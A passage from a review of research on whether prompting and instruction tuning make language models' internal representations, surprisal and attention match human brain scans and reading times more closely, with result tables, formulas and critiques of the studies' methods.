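| 3 people, stories | Qwen | +0.89 | .007 | +1.22 |
| 3 people, stories | Phi-4 | +1.17 | .003 | −0.17 |
| 49 people, *The Little Prince* | LLaMA | +0.42 | .017 | +0.12 |
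| 49 people, *The Little Prince* | Qwen | +0.07 | .321 | +0.18 |
| 49 people, *The Little Prince* | Phi-4 | +0.17 | .214 | +0.16 |
| 10 people, sentences | LLaMA | +0.54 | .017 | +0.16 |
| 10 people, sentences | Qwen | +0.43 | .042 | +0.15 |
| 10 people, sentences | Phi-4 | +0.42 | .033 | +0.32 |

All nine displacements for the full prompts are positive, and seven are significant. The highest, +1.56, comes from only three people, and in the largest group only LLaMA is clearly above chance. The team also reported each result at whichever layer gave the best score, which inflates the figures. To measure this inflation, they applied the same selection to randomly relabelled prompts, along with versions of the models they had fine-tuned on each domain. The random labels averaged +0.31 and the correct ones +0.55. More than half of the average score could come from picking the best layer, although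 the rest is still far more than chance would produce (p = .0002).

Sourati and colleagues ran a second control that addresses a weakness of Ren and colleagues' noise prompts, which were random words. They wrote fluent prompts that told the model it was an expert in an irrelevant field, such as vintage typewriter restoration or the anatomy of zebra stripes. With LLaMA, the matching domain prompt ranked above chance in 16 of 18 cases (six regions in each of the three story listeners). The irrelevant prompts did so in 7, where 9 would be expected by chance. Fluency and the expert role therefore can't explain the result, and something about the prompt's subject must matter.

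It is less clear whether the instruction adds much beyond its keywords. Full prompts beat keywords alone in seven of nine comparisons and averaged +0.63 against +0.26. But one of those seven wins was only 0.17 against 0.16, and the team scored the keywords at the layer that best suited the full prompts, which favors the full prompts. Seven or more wins in nine would also happen by chance about 9% of the time. For Qwen, the keywords alone did better in both story datasets.

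The regional effects are also small in absolute terms. In the group of 49, LLaMA's predictions for a region correlated with brain activity there only about 0.0004 better with the matching prompt than with the other prompts. Over the whole brain, the prompts changed LLaMA's prediction accuracy by 0.1% (p = .88), even though the displacement in the same analysis was +0.28 (p = .033).

This is a problem for any claim that rests on an overall score. Ren and colleagues randomly sampled a thousand voxels from each reader, which comes close to a whole-brain average. That average can stay the same while a prompt improves the match in some regions and worsens it in others. If it rises by 0.01, the gain could come from regions that respond to thinking about other people, which would at least be relevant to intentions, or from visual areas that respond to the length of a sentence.

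The lack of an overall gain in 49 people also makes the gain in Ren's five readers look less general. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different prompts and different measures of brain similarity. The input format may matter too. Sourati and colleagues put *The Little Prince* into the chat template and read the model's representation at the point where its reply would begin. If prompts helped in the earlier experiment mainly by making a bare sentence look more like a chat, they should add little once the template is in place.

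The team also fine-tuned some models on texts in odd styles, such as pirate English or alternating capitals. These models differed from one another nearly four times as much as the domain experts did, but the differences did not follow the brain's division of labour, so a model can respond strongly to an intervention without becoming more brain-like. When the team rescored LLaMA on only those moments when a story was about a region's own domain, the displacement did not rise. If the social prompt had helped the model work out what the characters wanted, we would expect its advantage to be largest in passages about people. Instead, the prompt seems to affect how the model represents the whole text.

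### Instructions for a film

Oota and colleagues found a much larger overall effect with films. Four people were scanned while they watched films including *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The researchers gave the films to models that take in video and text, each time with one of 13 instructions, and tested the encoding models on a film not used to fit them. They divided each score by a noise ceiling based on how well the other viewers' scans predicted each person's activity. On this scale, Qwen-2.5-VL scored 0.746 with task instructions and 0.639 without a prompt, a gain of about 17%.

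The best instruction across the whole brain was "Can you describe the video content in detail?", but others did well in particular regions. The request to summarise the storyline and its central conflict gave the best predictions in 28% of voxels in the posterior cingulate cortex, which contributes to memory for events, and in 20% of voxels in the angular gyrus, which helps combine information into a narrative. The question about the characters' emotions gave the best predictions in 26% of voxels in the middle frontal gyrus. An equal split among the 13 instructions would be about 8% each.

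These percentages count only which instruction won each comparison, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The overlap between instructions is large. For any two of them, between 47% and 92% of the whole-brain activity they explained was explained by both.

The main difficulty is that the researchers averaged the model's internal representations over the tokens it wrote in reply, whereas the models that Ren and colleagues tested wrote nothing. The averaged representations are therefore of a plot summary when the instruction is to summarise the plot, and of a detailed description when it is to describe the film in detail. The best instruction may be the one that produces the fullest account of what the viewers saw and heard. That would be a real effect of the instruction, and it requires the model to recognise the stated task, but it would not show that the model processes the film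 itself more as a viewer does.

The result can also be read as more favourable to prompts. The viewers had no task except to watch, but people generally follow a film's story without being told to, so an instruction to follow the story may give the model the same task. This reading agrees with Ismayilzada and colleagues' finding that brain similarity depends on giving the model roughly the same task as the person.

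As a control, the team replaced the instruction with a row of # characters. With real instructions, early layers best matched sensory areas of the brain and later layers best matched language areas. With the # characters, early layers were the best match everywhere. But a row of symbols differs from an instruction in fluency as well as meaning, so the differences among the 13 instructions are better evidence that content matters.

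The team also compared the tuned Qwen-2.5-VL with a version without instruction tuning. In the untuned version, instructions with similar texts produced similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.78 across pairs of instructions). In the tuned version, the correlation was only 0.14. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning makes a model depend less on surface wording and more on the task. That is possible, but they measured text similarity with programs that capture meaning as well as wording. Instructions with nearly the same meaning should produce similar representations, so a low correlation is not obviously good. A proper test would use paraphrases of one instruction, but the 13 instructions in the study were all for different tasks.

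In a follow-up study, *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tried four instructions about narrative and again found patterns that varied by region. Longer clips, up to 24 seconds, also substantially improved the match with viewers for models that combine video and language.

### A nearly identical request, tested on reading times

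The closest test of the prompt that Ren and colleagues used comes from reading research. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared 26 models with two sets of English reading data, the Dundee Corpus (eye movements over newspaper articles) and the Natural Stories Corpus (self-paced reading). They tried nine prompts on the seven models that had had alignment training, which came from the LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families. One of the prompts, "Please complete the following sentence:", differs by one word from "Please complete the following text:".

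They scored each model by its predictive power, which is how much its surprisal improves a regression's fit to reading times. For a single word, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, write the improvement as a difference of log-likelihoods:

$$\Delta(w_t) = \log f_{\text{with}}(\mathrm{RT}_t) - \log f_{\text{without}}(\mathrm{RT}_t)$$

Here RT<sub>t</sub> is the time people spent on the word, and *f* is the probability density that each regression gives to that time. Suppose readers took 280 milliseconds, the regression without surprisal predicts 250, and the one with surprisal predicts 270. If both treat errors as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, the improvement is (30² − 10²) / (2 × 50²), or 0.16. The improvement is negative for a word where surprisal makes the prediction worse. The predictive power is the average improvement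 over all the words.

When a prompt *r* comes before the text, surprisal becomes prompt-conditioned:

$$s(w_t \mid r) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid r, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The scores for surprisal, averaged within each family, were as follows (higher is better):

| Instruction | LLaMA-2, Dundee | Falcon, Dundee | GPT-3.5, Dundee | LLaMA-2, Stories | Falcon, Stories | GPT-3.5, Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
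| No prompt | 8.92 | 10.12 | 9.13 | 6.20 | 7.02 | 5.56 |
| Complete the sentence | 8.42 | 9.60 | 6.98 | 4.94 | 7.13 | 4.69 |
| Simple grammar | 8.20 | 9.73 | 6.20 | 3.84 | 7.38 | 5.83 |
| Careful grammar | 8.63 | 9.46 | 6.56 | 4.34 | 7.46 | 5.23 |
| Complex grammar | 8.18 | 9.46 | 5.90 | 4.64 | 7.10 | 4.07 |
| Simple vocabulary | 7.93 | 9.49 | 5.92 | 3.61 | 6.77 | 4.79 |
| Careful word choice | 8.10 | 9.16 | 6.63 | 3.79 | 7.30 | 5.30 |
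| Difficult vocabulary | 7.79 | 8.81 | 5.77 | 3.66 | 6.01 | 3.88 |
| Human-like | 8.83 | 8.82 | 5.54 | 4.29 | 5.46 | 2.95 |
| Human-like, with the aim explained | 8.90 | 9.16 | 5.95 | 4.76 | 5.99 | 3.23 |

The plain request lowered the score in five of the six columns and raised it very slightly in the other. Of the 54 combinations of instruction, model family and corpus, 48 scored lower than the same models without a prompt. On this measure, the kind of request that slightly raised brain similarity makes models less like human readers.

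The researchers changed the prompts for LLaMA-2's columns. When they gave these models "Please complete the following sentence:" without the chat format, the models tended to write more questions from a user. One output was a fill-in-the-blank exercise about children who find some treasure, with four possible locations and the answer. Even an explicit prompt did not reliably convey what the researchers wanted, so they put LLaMA-2's prompts into its chat format and changed the plain request to "Please generate a sentence." This matters for the brain study too, because Ren and colleagues gave LLaMA2-chat models nearly the same request, apparently without the chat format.

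The prompt in the last row of the table is the most relevant to user intent, because it states the experimenter's purpose more directly than any other prompt in these experiments. It tells the model that the researchers want to reproduce human reading times and asks it to predict the next word as noisily as a person would. It lowered the surprisal score in all six columns, though only negligibly for LLaMA-2 on Dundee.

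Kuribayashi and colleagues checked that the models responded to the instructions by having them continue the openings of 20 newspaper sentences. The smallest LLaMA-2 wrote sentences averaging 12 words when told to keep the grammar simple and 44 when told to make it complex. Falcon 7B's averages were 13 and 24. The models were therefore sensitive to the instructions' meaning in a basic way, even though they matched human reading less well. Asking for simple grammar usually produced a better match than asking for complex grammar. The researchers suggest that models tend towards wordier continuations than readers expect, and that asking for simple language partly corrects this.

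The result reversed when the researchers used entropy instead of surprisal, with prompts improving the fit in 60 of 72 combinations. Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, so it measures the model's uncertainty before the word appears. For Falcon on the Dundee Corpus, the request to complete the sentence lowered the surprisal score from 10.12 to 9.60 but raised the score for ordinary entropy from 7.67 to 9.45. The explanation of the experiment's purpose also raised the entropy scores for both families on both corpora. The models, prompts and readers were the same, so whether a prompt made the models "more human-like" depended on whether the researchers used surprisal or entropy.

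Even the best prompts did not bring the tuned models up to the standard of small base models. OPT 125M, a base model with a fraction of the parameters, had surprisal scores of 15.65 on Dundee and 15.54 on Natural Stories. Among base models, the better a model predicts text, the worse its surprisal generally fits reading times. Tuned models fell below the base models' trend line for this relation in 32 of 34 results without prompts and 448 of 468 with prompts. The same few models and readers recur, so these are far from 468 independent tests, but the direction is clear.

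Tuned models look worse when compared with the trend than when compared directly with their base counterparts. In eight of 14 cases, the tuned model's surprisal fitted reading times better than the base model's. But tuning also made most of these models worse at predicting ordinary text, and models that predict text less well normally fit reading times better. The trend line accounts for this, and it predicts a better fit than the tuned models achieved.

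### Asking a model how hard a word is

Experimenters can also ask a model directly which words are hard to process, instead of using its probabilities. Kuribayashi and colleagues showed models three worked examples and asked them to rank the words of a sentence by difficulty. The rankings' average correlations with actual reading times ranged from −0.04 to 0.13, depending on the model, corpus and wording, while the same models' surprisal gave correlations of 0.16 to 0.32. The models also reported their own probabilities poorly. When asked to order words by probability, they gave answers that correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2 with their computed surprisal values.

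Newer models do better on some data. Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to estimate in milliseconds how long an average reader spends on each word. For self-paced reading of the Natural Stories, the answers explained only 2% to 5% of the variance. For eye-tracking data from news articles, they explained about 27%, and about 35% when the prompt included three examples. (A Llama model sometimes answered with computer code, so the team left it out.)

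The two datasets probably differ because word length and frequency explain how long the eyes rest on a word much better than they explain self-paced reading times. A model can therefore get a fair score on eye-tracking data by giving bigger numbers to long, rare words. In the Natural Stories self-paced reading data, length, frequency and surprisal together accounted for only 8% of the variance.

Clark and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on part of the data. With 108 sentences of self-paced reading, the share of variance explained rose to between 15% and 21%. With 303 sentences of eye-tracking data, GPT-4o mini reached 57%, but Gemma and Qwen did worse than they had with a prompt alone. The gains show that the models contain information about reading difficulty that asking them doesn't bring out. This doesn't mean the models find the same words difficult, since a psychologist could make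 similar estimates for a stranger without reading at that person's pace.

### Why brain scans and reading times can disagree

The brain comparisons all use a model's internal representations, while reading-time studies usually use only each word's surprisal. A prompt can make the representations match brain activity better and still make surprisal a worse predictor of reading times.

Instructions to complete a sentence are particularly likely to do this, because they directly affect the prediction of the next word. Suppose that a newspaper article contains the word "deteriorated", and that a model without a prompt gives it a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits of surprisal. If a prompt tells the model to use the simplest vocabulary possible, it might lower the probability to 1/1024, or 10 bits. The model is right to follow the instruction, but neither the journalist nor the reader received it.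 The word therefore takes just as long to read, and the extra 4 bits don't correspond to anything in the human data.

The human data differ too. Each reading time is for a single word and is typically a few hundred milliseconds. In the film experiment, the scanner took an image every 1.49 seconds, and the researchers had to allow for blood flow lagging several seconds behind nerve cell activity. Each image therefore mixes responses to many words. A model that represents the topic of a passage well can score highly on such data even if its word-by-word predictions are unlike a reader's.

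Still, the measure taken from the model seems to matter at least as much as whether the human data come from brain scans or eye tracking. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that surprisal from larger models predicts brain scans less well, as it does reading times. Ren and colleagues found the opposite for internal representations, with larger LLaMA2 models scoring higher. Earlier work traced larger models' poorer predictions of reading times mainly to content words such as nouns and verbs, to which they assign lower surprisal than smaller models do.

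Models' internal representations can also help predict reading times. In *Probing for Reading Times*, representations from early layers predicted first-fixation and gaze durations better than surprisal did, while surprisal better predicted total reading time. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) computes surprisal at every layer instead of only the last, and argues that models resemble human readers in their internal layers. If so, a prompt might worsen the fit at the output without affecting a closer fit in earlier layers. Kuribayashi's prompt experiment could not have detected this because it used only output probabilities.

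Training can make a model's processing more human-like, which the prompts mostly failed to do. Kiegeland and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models so that their surprisal would better predict human reading times, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The fit improved on three sets of eye-tracking data, but the models became worse at predicting the next word and at standard language tasks.

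## Does alignment training make a model read more like a human, or only react more to instructions?

Alignment training makes models react more to instructions, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes them read more like people. Aw and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises models' similarity to the human brain by about 6%. Another team, which used eye movements and an unusual kind of brain comparison, found no benefit. On the models both teams tested, the effect is a few per cent at most and often negative.

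### A gain of 6%, mostly from one family of models

Aw and colleagues used encoding models of the brain's language network to compare eight base models with 17 instruction-tuned versions. The models received the same text as the people in the scanner, with no instructions. Instruction tuning raised brain similarity by 6.9% on Pereira's sentences, 8.0% on scans of five people listening to stories and 3.8% on the *Harry Potter* chapter.

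Twelve of the 17 tuned models are versions of T5, which first learns by filling gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Averaging the per-model scores by family gives a gain of about 7.5% for T5 and 2.2% for LLaMA. The T5 results vary a lot: T5-large gained 17% in one tuned version and 26% in another, while both tuned versions of the largest T5 lost between 2% and 3%. The team also tested tuned versions of four GPT-2 models, which all scored lower than their base models. It left these out of the headline figure because they did little better than chance on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they had probably learned little from the tuning. That is a fair reason, but including them would cut the average gain to between 4% and 5%.

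Aw and colleagues suggest that some larger models, including LLaMA, gained little because their base versions were already close to the noise ceiling. On Pereira's sentences, the three LLaMA base models score between 0.405 and 0.426, well above the ceiling of 0.359. No model should exceed a correctly estimated ceiling by that much, so either the estimate is too low or the models are predicting something in the scans other than the readers' response to the text.

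Tuning did not bring a similar gain in predicting reading times. The team correlated how hard each word was for a model to predict with the self-paced reading times of 179 people. For half of the tuned models, the correlation was no higher than for the base model. It rose from 0.204 to 0.206 for LLaMA-7B after tuning on Alpaca (52,000 instruction examples). After T5-large was tuned on FLAN, a much larger set, its correlation fell from 0.303 to 0.145, even though the same training raised its brain similarity by 17%. Kuribayashi and colleagues used a stricter measure and also found no general benefit of tuning for predicting reading times.

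### Training on the same answers without the instructions

The gain in brain similarity could come from learning to follow instructions or simply from more training. To test this, Aw and colleagues tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, one on the full examples and the other on the same examples with the instructions removed. In one example, they deleted "Write a short paragraph about the given topic" but kept the topic and the paragraph. Brain similarity rose in both copies, but more in the one trained with instructions. They conclude that the extra text and learning to follow instructions both contribute.

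The conclusion is reasonable, but the ablation removes more than practice at following instructions. An example without its instruction is shorter and often less coherent. Some Alpaca examples have no separate input, so the second copy saw only the answers from those. A better control would turn each instruction into a statement, such as "Here is a short paragraph about renewable energy", so that the text makes sense without containing a request.

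The second copy may also have learned to follow instructions to some degree. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) studies how other kinds of training can produce this ability, and Aw and colleagues don't report whether their second copy had it. They also describe only one training run of each kind, so some of the gap between the copies could be ordinary variation between runs.

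They emphasise knowledge of the world in explaining brain similarity. Across the tuned models, brain similarity correlated at 0.81 with scores on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but at only 0.16 with scores on language-understanding tasks. However, brain similarity correlated even more strongly with model size (0.95), and larger models know more. The exam scores also cover only the tuned models, so they can help explain why brain similarity differs among those models, but not what tuning changed.

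### Eye movements improve with size, not tuning

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, compared models with people who read five science articles in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. They used the models' attention rather than internal representations or surprisal. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it processes a new one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to those earlier words.

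The human counterpart is a regressive saccade, a jump of the eyes back to an earlier word. The team counted how often a reader jumped from the later word to the earlier one for each of the 7,388 word pairs within the 148 sentences. It then used regression to predict these counts from the weights that a layer's heads gave to the same pairs. For the fMRI comparison, it built a similar table of word pairs for each voxel by adding up the brain signal when the eyes jumped back.

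Larger models matched both kinds of data better, while tuned models did no better than base models of the same size. An earlier version, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), gives the eye-movement scores as percentages of a ceiling based on agreement between readers. GPT-2 with 774 million parameters reached 35%, LLaMA 7B 53% and LLaMA 65B 64%. The tuned 7B models, Alpaca and Vicuna, reached 52.5% and 51.9%. The team reported in 2023 that tuning lowered the scores by a small but significant amount, but in 2025 it reported no significant difference.

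The same pattern appeared when people listened to a Chinese audiobook, with the larger LLaMA3 model scoring above the smaller one and no effect of tuning. But the results were mixed for scans taken while the listeners answered multiple-choice questions about the story. The tuned version of LLaMA3 8B scored below its base model (0.211 against 0.219), while the tuned 70B version scored above its own (0.259 against 0.243). The team reports both differences as significant, although no brain region stood out for the 70B models. These results don't settle whether instruction tuning helps when listeners have a task to perform, which is where one would most expect it to.

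Gao and colleagues also looked for an effect of tasks in the reading data. Tuned models did not match readers better in later articles, as they might have if answering ten questions after each article had led people to start reading with the questions in mind.

In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer questioned the use of attention to predict brain activity, since most researchers use surprisal or internal representations. Another, Samuel Nastase, asked how the fMRI analysis allowed for the lag in blood flow. The published method adds up the signal at the moment of each jump and doesn't describe a correction. Nastase also pointed out that regressions with more predictors fit better by chance, which matters because larger models have more heads. The published fMRI analysis tests its predictions on held-out sentences. For the eye movements, the problem is probably minor. LLaMA 65B has 32 more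 heads than the 7B model, and 32 random predictors would add roughly 32/7,388, or 0.004, to the variance explained. With a ceiling of about 0.156, that is under three of the 11 percentage points between the two models, if the word pairs are treated as independent. A tuned model has as many heads as its base model, so the problem doesn't affect the comparison between them.

How much a model reads like a human also depends on which humans it is compared with. Every model tested in 2023 matched non-native readers of English better than native readers, and neither model size nor tuning reversed this. LLaMA 7B, for example, reached 62% of the ceiling for the non-native group and 53% for the native group. Non-native readers looked back more often and in more fixed patterns, such as returning to the previous word.

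### How attention changes when an instruction comes first

Gao and colleagues also tested how strongly models react to instructions. They gave a model a sentence from the articles, such as "Could humans live on Mars some day?", and recorded the attention weights among the sentence's words. They then put "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" in front and recorded the weights again. They kept only the weights among the original sentence's words and rescaled them so each word's weights again added up to 1. As a control, they used a noise prompt, "Cigarette first steel convenience champion."

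To measure the change, they compared the two sets of weights word by word. If A<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub> are the weights for word i without and with the prompt, the formula for one attention head is

$$D(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[D_{KL}(A_i\,\|\,B_i)+D_{KL}(B_i\,\|\,A_i)\right]$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

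The result is zero if the prompt changes nothing and grows as the weights differ more. The team calls this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the printed formula is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and for a single word it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that, when processing a word, a model gives two earlier words weights of 0.5 each without an instruction, and 0.9 and 0.1 with one. The printed formula gives 0.44, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.10. If the weights with the instruction are instead 0.999 and 0.001, the printed formula gives 1.72 and the divergence is 0.21. The first figure roughly quadruples while the second doubles, so a few words that a model almost ignores could dominate the printed measure. If the team's code follows the formula,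 the team's figures are not comparable with Jensen-Shannon divergences from other studies. This alone is unlikely to explain a consistent difference between tuned and base models, however.

In the 2025 version, instructions changed attention significantly more in Alpaca and Vicuna than in LLaMA, at both 7B and 13B. The noise prompt produced no significant difference between tuned and base models, so the tuned models do not react more strongly to just any extra words.

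The two versions used the same models, instructions and articles but report different results for the base models. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that LLaMA reacted to instructions, especially in its early layers. Its reaction faded in the later layers, while Alpaca's and Vicuna's grew. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that LLaMA showed no sensitivity to instructions.

The difference may come from how the team defined sensitivity. The divergence is zero only if attention doesn't change at all, so "no sensitivity" requires a threshold. In 2023 the team used the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B that differed in minor details of their training as the threshold, and LLaMA exceeded it. The 2025 version describes no such threshold and compares the models with one another. It also calculates the divergence for each head before averaging, whereas in 2023 the team averaged the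 heads first. This change should, if anything, make the 2025 figures larger.

The 2023 account is more informative because it suggests that an instruction affects a base model internally, and that tuning carries this effect through to the layers closest to the output. That would fit GPT-3's reply to the request for a frog story, which repeated the form of the request without carrying it out.

A larger divergence does not show that a model understood the instruction, because a model that prepares to translate would get the same score as one whose attention merely becomes more erratic. Comparing attention under the translation and paraphrase requests would at least show whether the model distinguishes between them. As in Ren and colleagues' experiment, the control is also less fluent than a real instruction. Rescaling the weights hides how much attention the model pays to the instruction itself,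 where tuning probably has much of its effect.

### What tuning changes inside a model

Gao and colleagues' data mostly fit the view that tuning changes how a model responds more than how it processes an ordinary sentence. On plain sentences, the attention of tuned and base models of the same size differed little, except between Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 13B. Increasing model size from 7B to 13B changed attention much more.

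Studies of model output suggest the same conclusion. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after instruction tuning and found that most of the changes were in stylistic tokens, such as discourse markers and transitional words, while the factual content came from the base model. It also cites knowledge-intervention experiments by Ren and colleagues (a different Ren from the brain study), which suggest that tuning connects instructions to a model's existing knowledge instead of adding new knowledge.

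A model can even learn to perform a task differently without any change to its internal representations. In a simplified setting, *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) compares ways of updating how a model performs certain tasks. Retraining only the output layer, which turns the final representations into token probabilities, gave perfect accuracy on the updated tasks. Accuracy on the other tasks fell by 0.12, compared with 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning. Real instruction tuning usually changes far more than the output layer, but the example shows that a model can get better at following instructions without reading them differently.

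A model can also react strongly to a prompt without reacting as a person would. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* mentions AutoPrompt, which automatically searches for the prompt that works best on a task and usually finds ones that people can barely understand.

### Why the brain results conflict

Aw's 6% and Gao's null result look less contradictory on the models both teams tested. The table shows the percentage change from the base model's score. The eye-movement and fMRI figures come from the 2023 version, which reports the scores and describes its fMRI analysis as preliminary.

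| Tuned model | Aw, brain similarity | Gao, eye movements | Gao, fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | +4.0% | −1.0% | −0.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | −1.3% | −2.1% | +3.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | +4.1% | −2.5% | −4.6% |

None of the three models improves on all three measures. Vicuna 7B gets worse in Aw's data and better in Gao's fMRI data, and Vicuna 13B does the reverse. Most of the conflict over the headline figure therefore comes from T5, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

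The two studies also use very different measures. Aw and colleagues predict brain activity from a model's internal representations, while Gao and colleagues predict it from attention. Since tuning barely changes attention on plain sentences, a score based on attention could hardly improve. The representations might still change, because they also depend on what a model does with the words it attends to. The effect of model size depends on the method too. Gao and colleagues found a steady improvement from LLaMA 7B to 65B, but in Aw's data the averages for LLaMA 7B, 13B and 33B are nearly the same (0.226, 0.220 and 0.227).

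Results can differ between measures even within one study. In an appendix, Aw and colleagues tested four newer models using three measures: encoding models, RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares how two systems relate the same items to one another. Instruction tuning left LLaMA-2-13B's encoding score unchanged at 1.08, raised its CKA score from 2.51 to 2.77 and lowered its RSA score from 0.68 to 0.65. LLaMA-2-7B's RSA score also fell. The team describes the trend as consistent across measures, but with RSA it holds only for the two Gemma models. Ren and colleagues, who also used RSA, found higher scores for the chat versions of LLaMA2.

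The studies examined different brain regions, which may explain some of this. Aw and colleagues used the language network, Ren and colleagues used random voxels, and Gao and colleagues searched the whole brain but only at moments when readers looked back. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* supports Aw and colleagues' finding. It reports higher correlations for instruction-tuned models than for their base models when people listened to natural text.

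The kind of training matters as well. Gao's main comparisons, between LLaMA and Alpaca or Vicuna, test only SFT. The team also tested tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral but compared them with LLaMA 7B instead of their own base models, so any effect of tuning can't be separated from differences between model families. Aw's main set includes one clear test of preference training, StableVicuna 13B, which is Vicuna 13B further trained with RLHF. It scored 0.225, compared with 0.229 for Vicuna 13B and 0.220 for LLaMA 13B. The drop from Vicuna is small and was seen in only one model, and StableVicuna still beat its base model, LLaMA, as Ren and colleagues' preference-trained models beat theirs.

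### What else brain-similarity scores can pick up

A more basic objection is that a model can predict brain scans fairly well for reasons that have little to do with language. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen when researchers randomly split samples into training and test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other. Suppose the second and fourth sentences of a passage about clarinets are in the training data and the third is in the test data. A regression can predict the scan for the third from the scans for the other two, as long as the model's representations contain some trace of the sentences' topic or position.

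Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor that contains no language and encodes only which samples are close together in time. It reproduced two well-known results from a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, including the finding that models with higher brain similarity are better at predicting the next word. In that study's data, both results largely disappeared when the test samples came from separate, continuous stretches. Position and word rate (the number of words per unit of time) also predicted the scans about as well as trained language models did.

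Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reached a related conclusion about Pereira's data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). They accounted for most of the trained models' scores using sentence length, position and fixed vectors for word meanings, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

This is relevant to Aw's results but doesn't invalidate them. For *Harry Potter*, Aw and colleagues tested on separate scanner runs and trimmed the ends of each run, which avoids the problem with random splits. For the other two datasets, they used existing software and don't describe the splits. The gain from tuning was smallest on *Harry Potter* and came almost entirely from T5 there. The scores of the five tuned LLaMA models changed by between −0.004 and +0.001. On the other hand, a base model and its tuned version are tested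 on the same sentences and splits, so a confound should raise both scores. It would explain the gain only if tuning made length or position easier to extract from the representations, which nobody has tested in these models.

Nastase, who reviewed Gao's paper, also published a signed review of Hadidi's in *Open reviews* (2025). He agrees that random splits undermine the earlier results but warns against dismissing the whole field. Many groups already test on continuous segments or new stories, and many remove the effect of word rate. Hadidi and colleagues also acknowledge that many studies avoid these errors. The disputed datasets have only five to ten participants, and some use short, artificial texts. A separate fMRI study of 100 people also found the link between brain similarity and next-word prediction.

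In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) still found the correlations after reducing the number of dimensions in the representations and trying other measures of similarity. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language. These results make it less likely that the correlations are merely due to the size of modern models' representations.

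The most sceptical study, Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), required models to beat several demanding controls, such as random features and the model's own features shifted in time. No model passed in any of 414 comparisons on three sets of electrical and magnetic brain recordings. In one dataset, brain recordings from one session did match those from another, so the method can detect real similarity. But only 35 of the 414 raw correlations were positive. Other groups routinely predict brain activity above chance, so the failure may be due as much to these data and features as to language models. Jia does not claim that the result holds generally.

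*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, presented in 2026, identifies which words contribute most to brain similarity and which contribute most to predicting the next word. The two sets were largely different. Prediction relied on syntax and on the most recent and earliest words, while brain similarity depended more on meaning and the wider discourse. This may help explain how tuning could raise T5's brain similarity while lowering its correlation with reading times, since that correlation depends on prediction.

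In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) directly reduced the brain similarity of BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model by training them to keep predicting words while removing information that could predict brain scans. Control models had the same training with the scans in scrambled order, which left no real link between text and brain to remove. On more than 200 language tests, the models with reduced brain similarity did significantly worse overall than the controls, especially on syntax and meaning. The effect was weaker for GPT-2, with p = .055 on one dataset and inconsistent results on the other.

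Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain similarity is necessary for linguistic competence. It is safer to conclude that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with information about grammar and meaning. This still helps answer the critics, because removing only traces of sentence position would probably not do so much damage. But a model could use the same information in a very different way from a brain, and *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers can't yet tell whether it does for language. In vision, they can compare a model's layers with known stages of processing in the brain, but the stages of language processing are not understood well enough. *Back to the Feature* adds that a single score, such as the 6% gain after tuning, hides which features produced it.

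### Different training objectives have different effects

The study of creative thinking suggests that asking about alignment training as a whole may be a mistake. Ismayilzada and colleagues used human ratings to divide people's ideas for unusual uses of objects into more and less creative groups. They then compared the brain activity associated with each group with several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. While the models were processing the prompt, all versions, including the base model, matched the brain activity for both groups about equally well. Differences appeared only once the models began to write.

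At that stage, the standard instruction-tuned version had positive brain similarity for both groups. A version trained with a preference method that rewards novelty, surprise, diversity and quality had it only for the more creative ideas. Ordinary SFT and ordinary DPO on the same data did not have this effect, so the training objective seems to matter more than the examples or the use of preferences. A version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 had negative similarity for the more creative ideas. In the Qwen family, models trained on mathematics or on R1's reasoning also had higher similarity for the less creative ideas than for the more creative ones, but in their case the similarity for the less creative ideas was positive.

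The representations at this stage include each model's own writing, as in Oota and colleagues' film experiment. The training may therefore have changed what the models wrote but not how they read the prompt, which would fit with their similar scores before they began to write.

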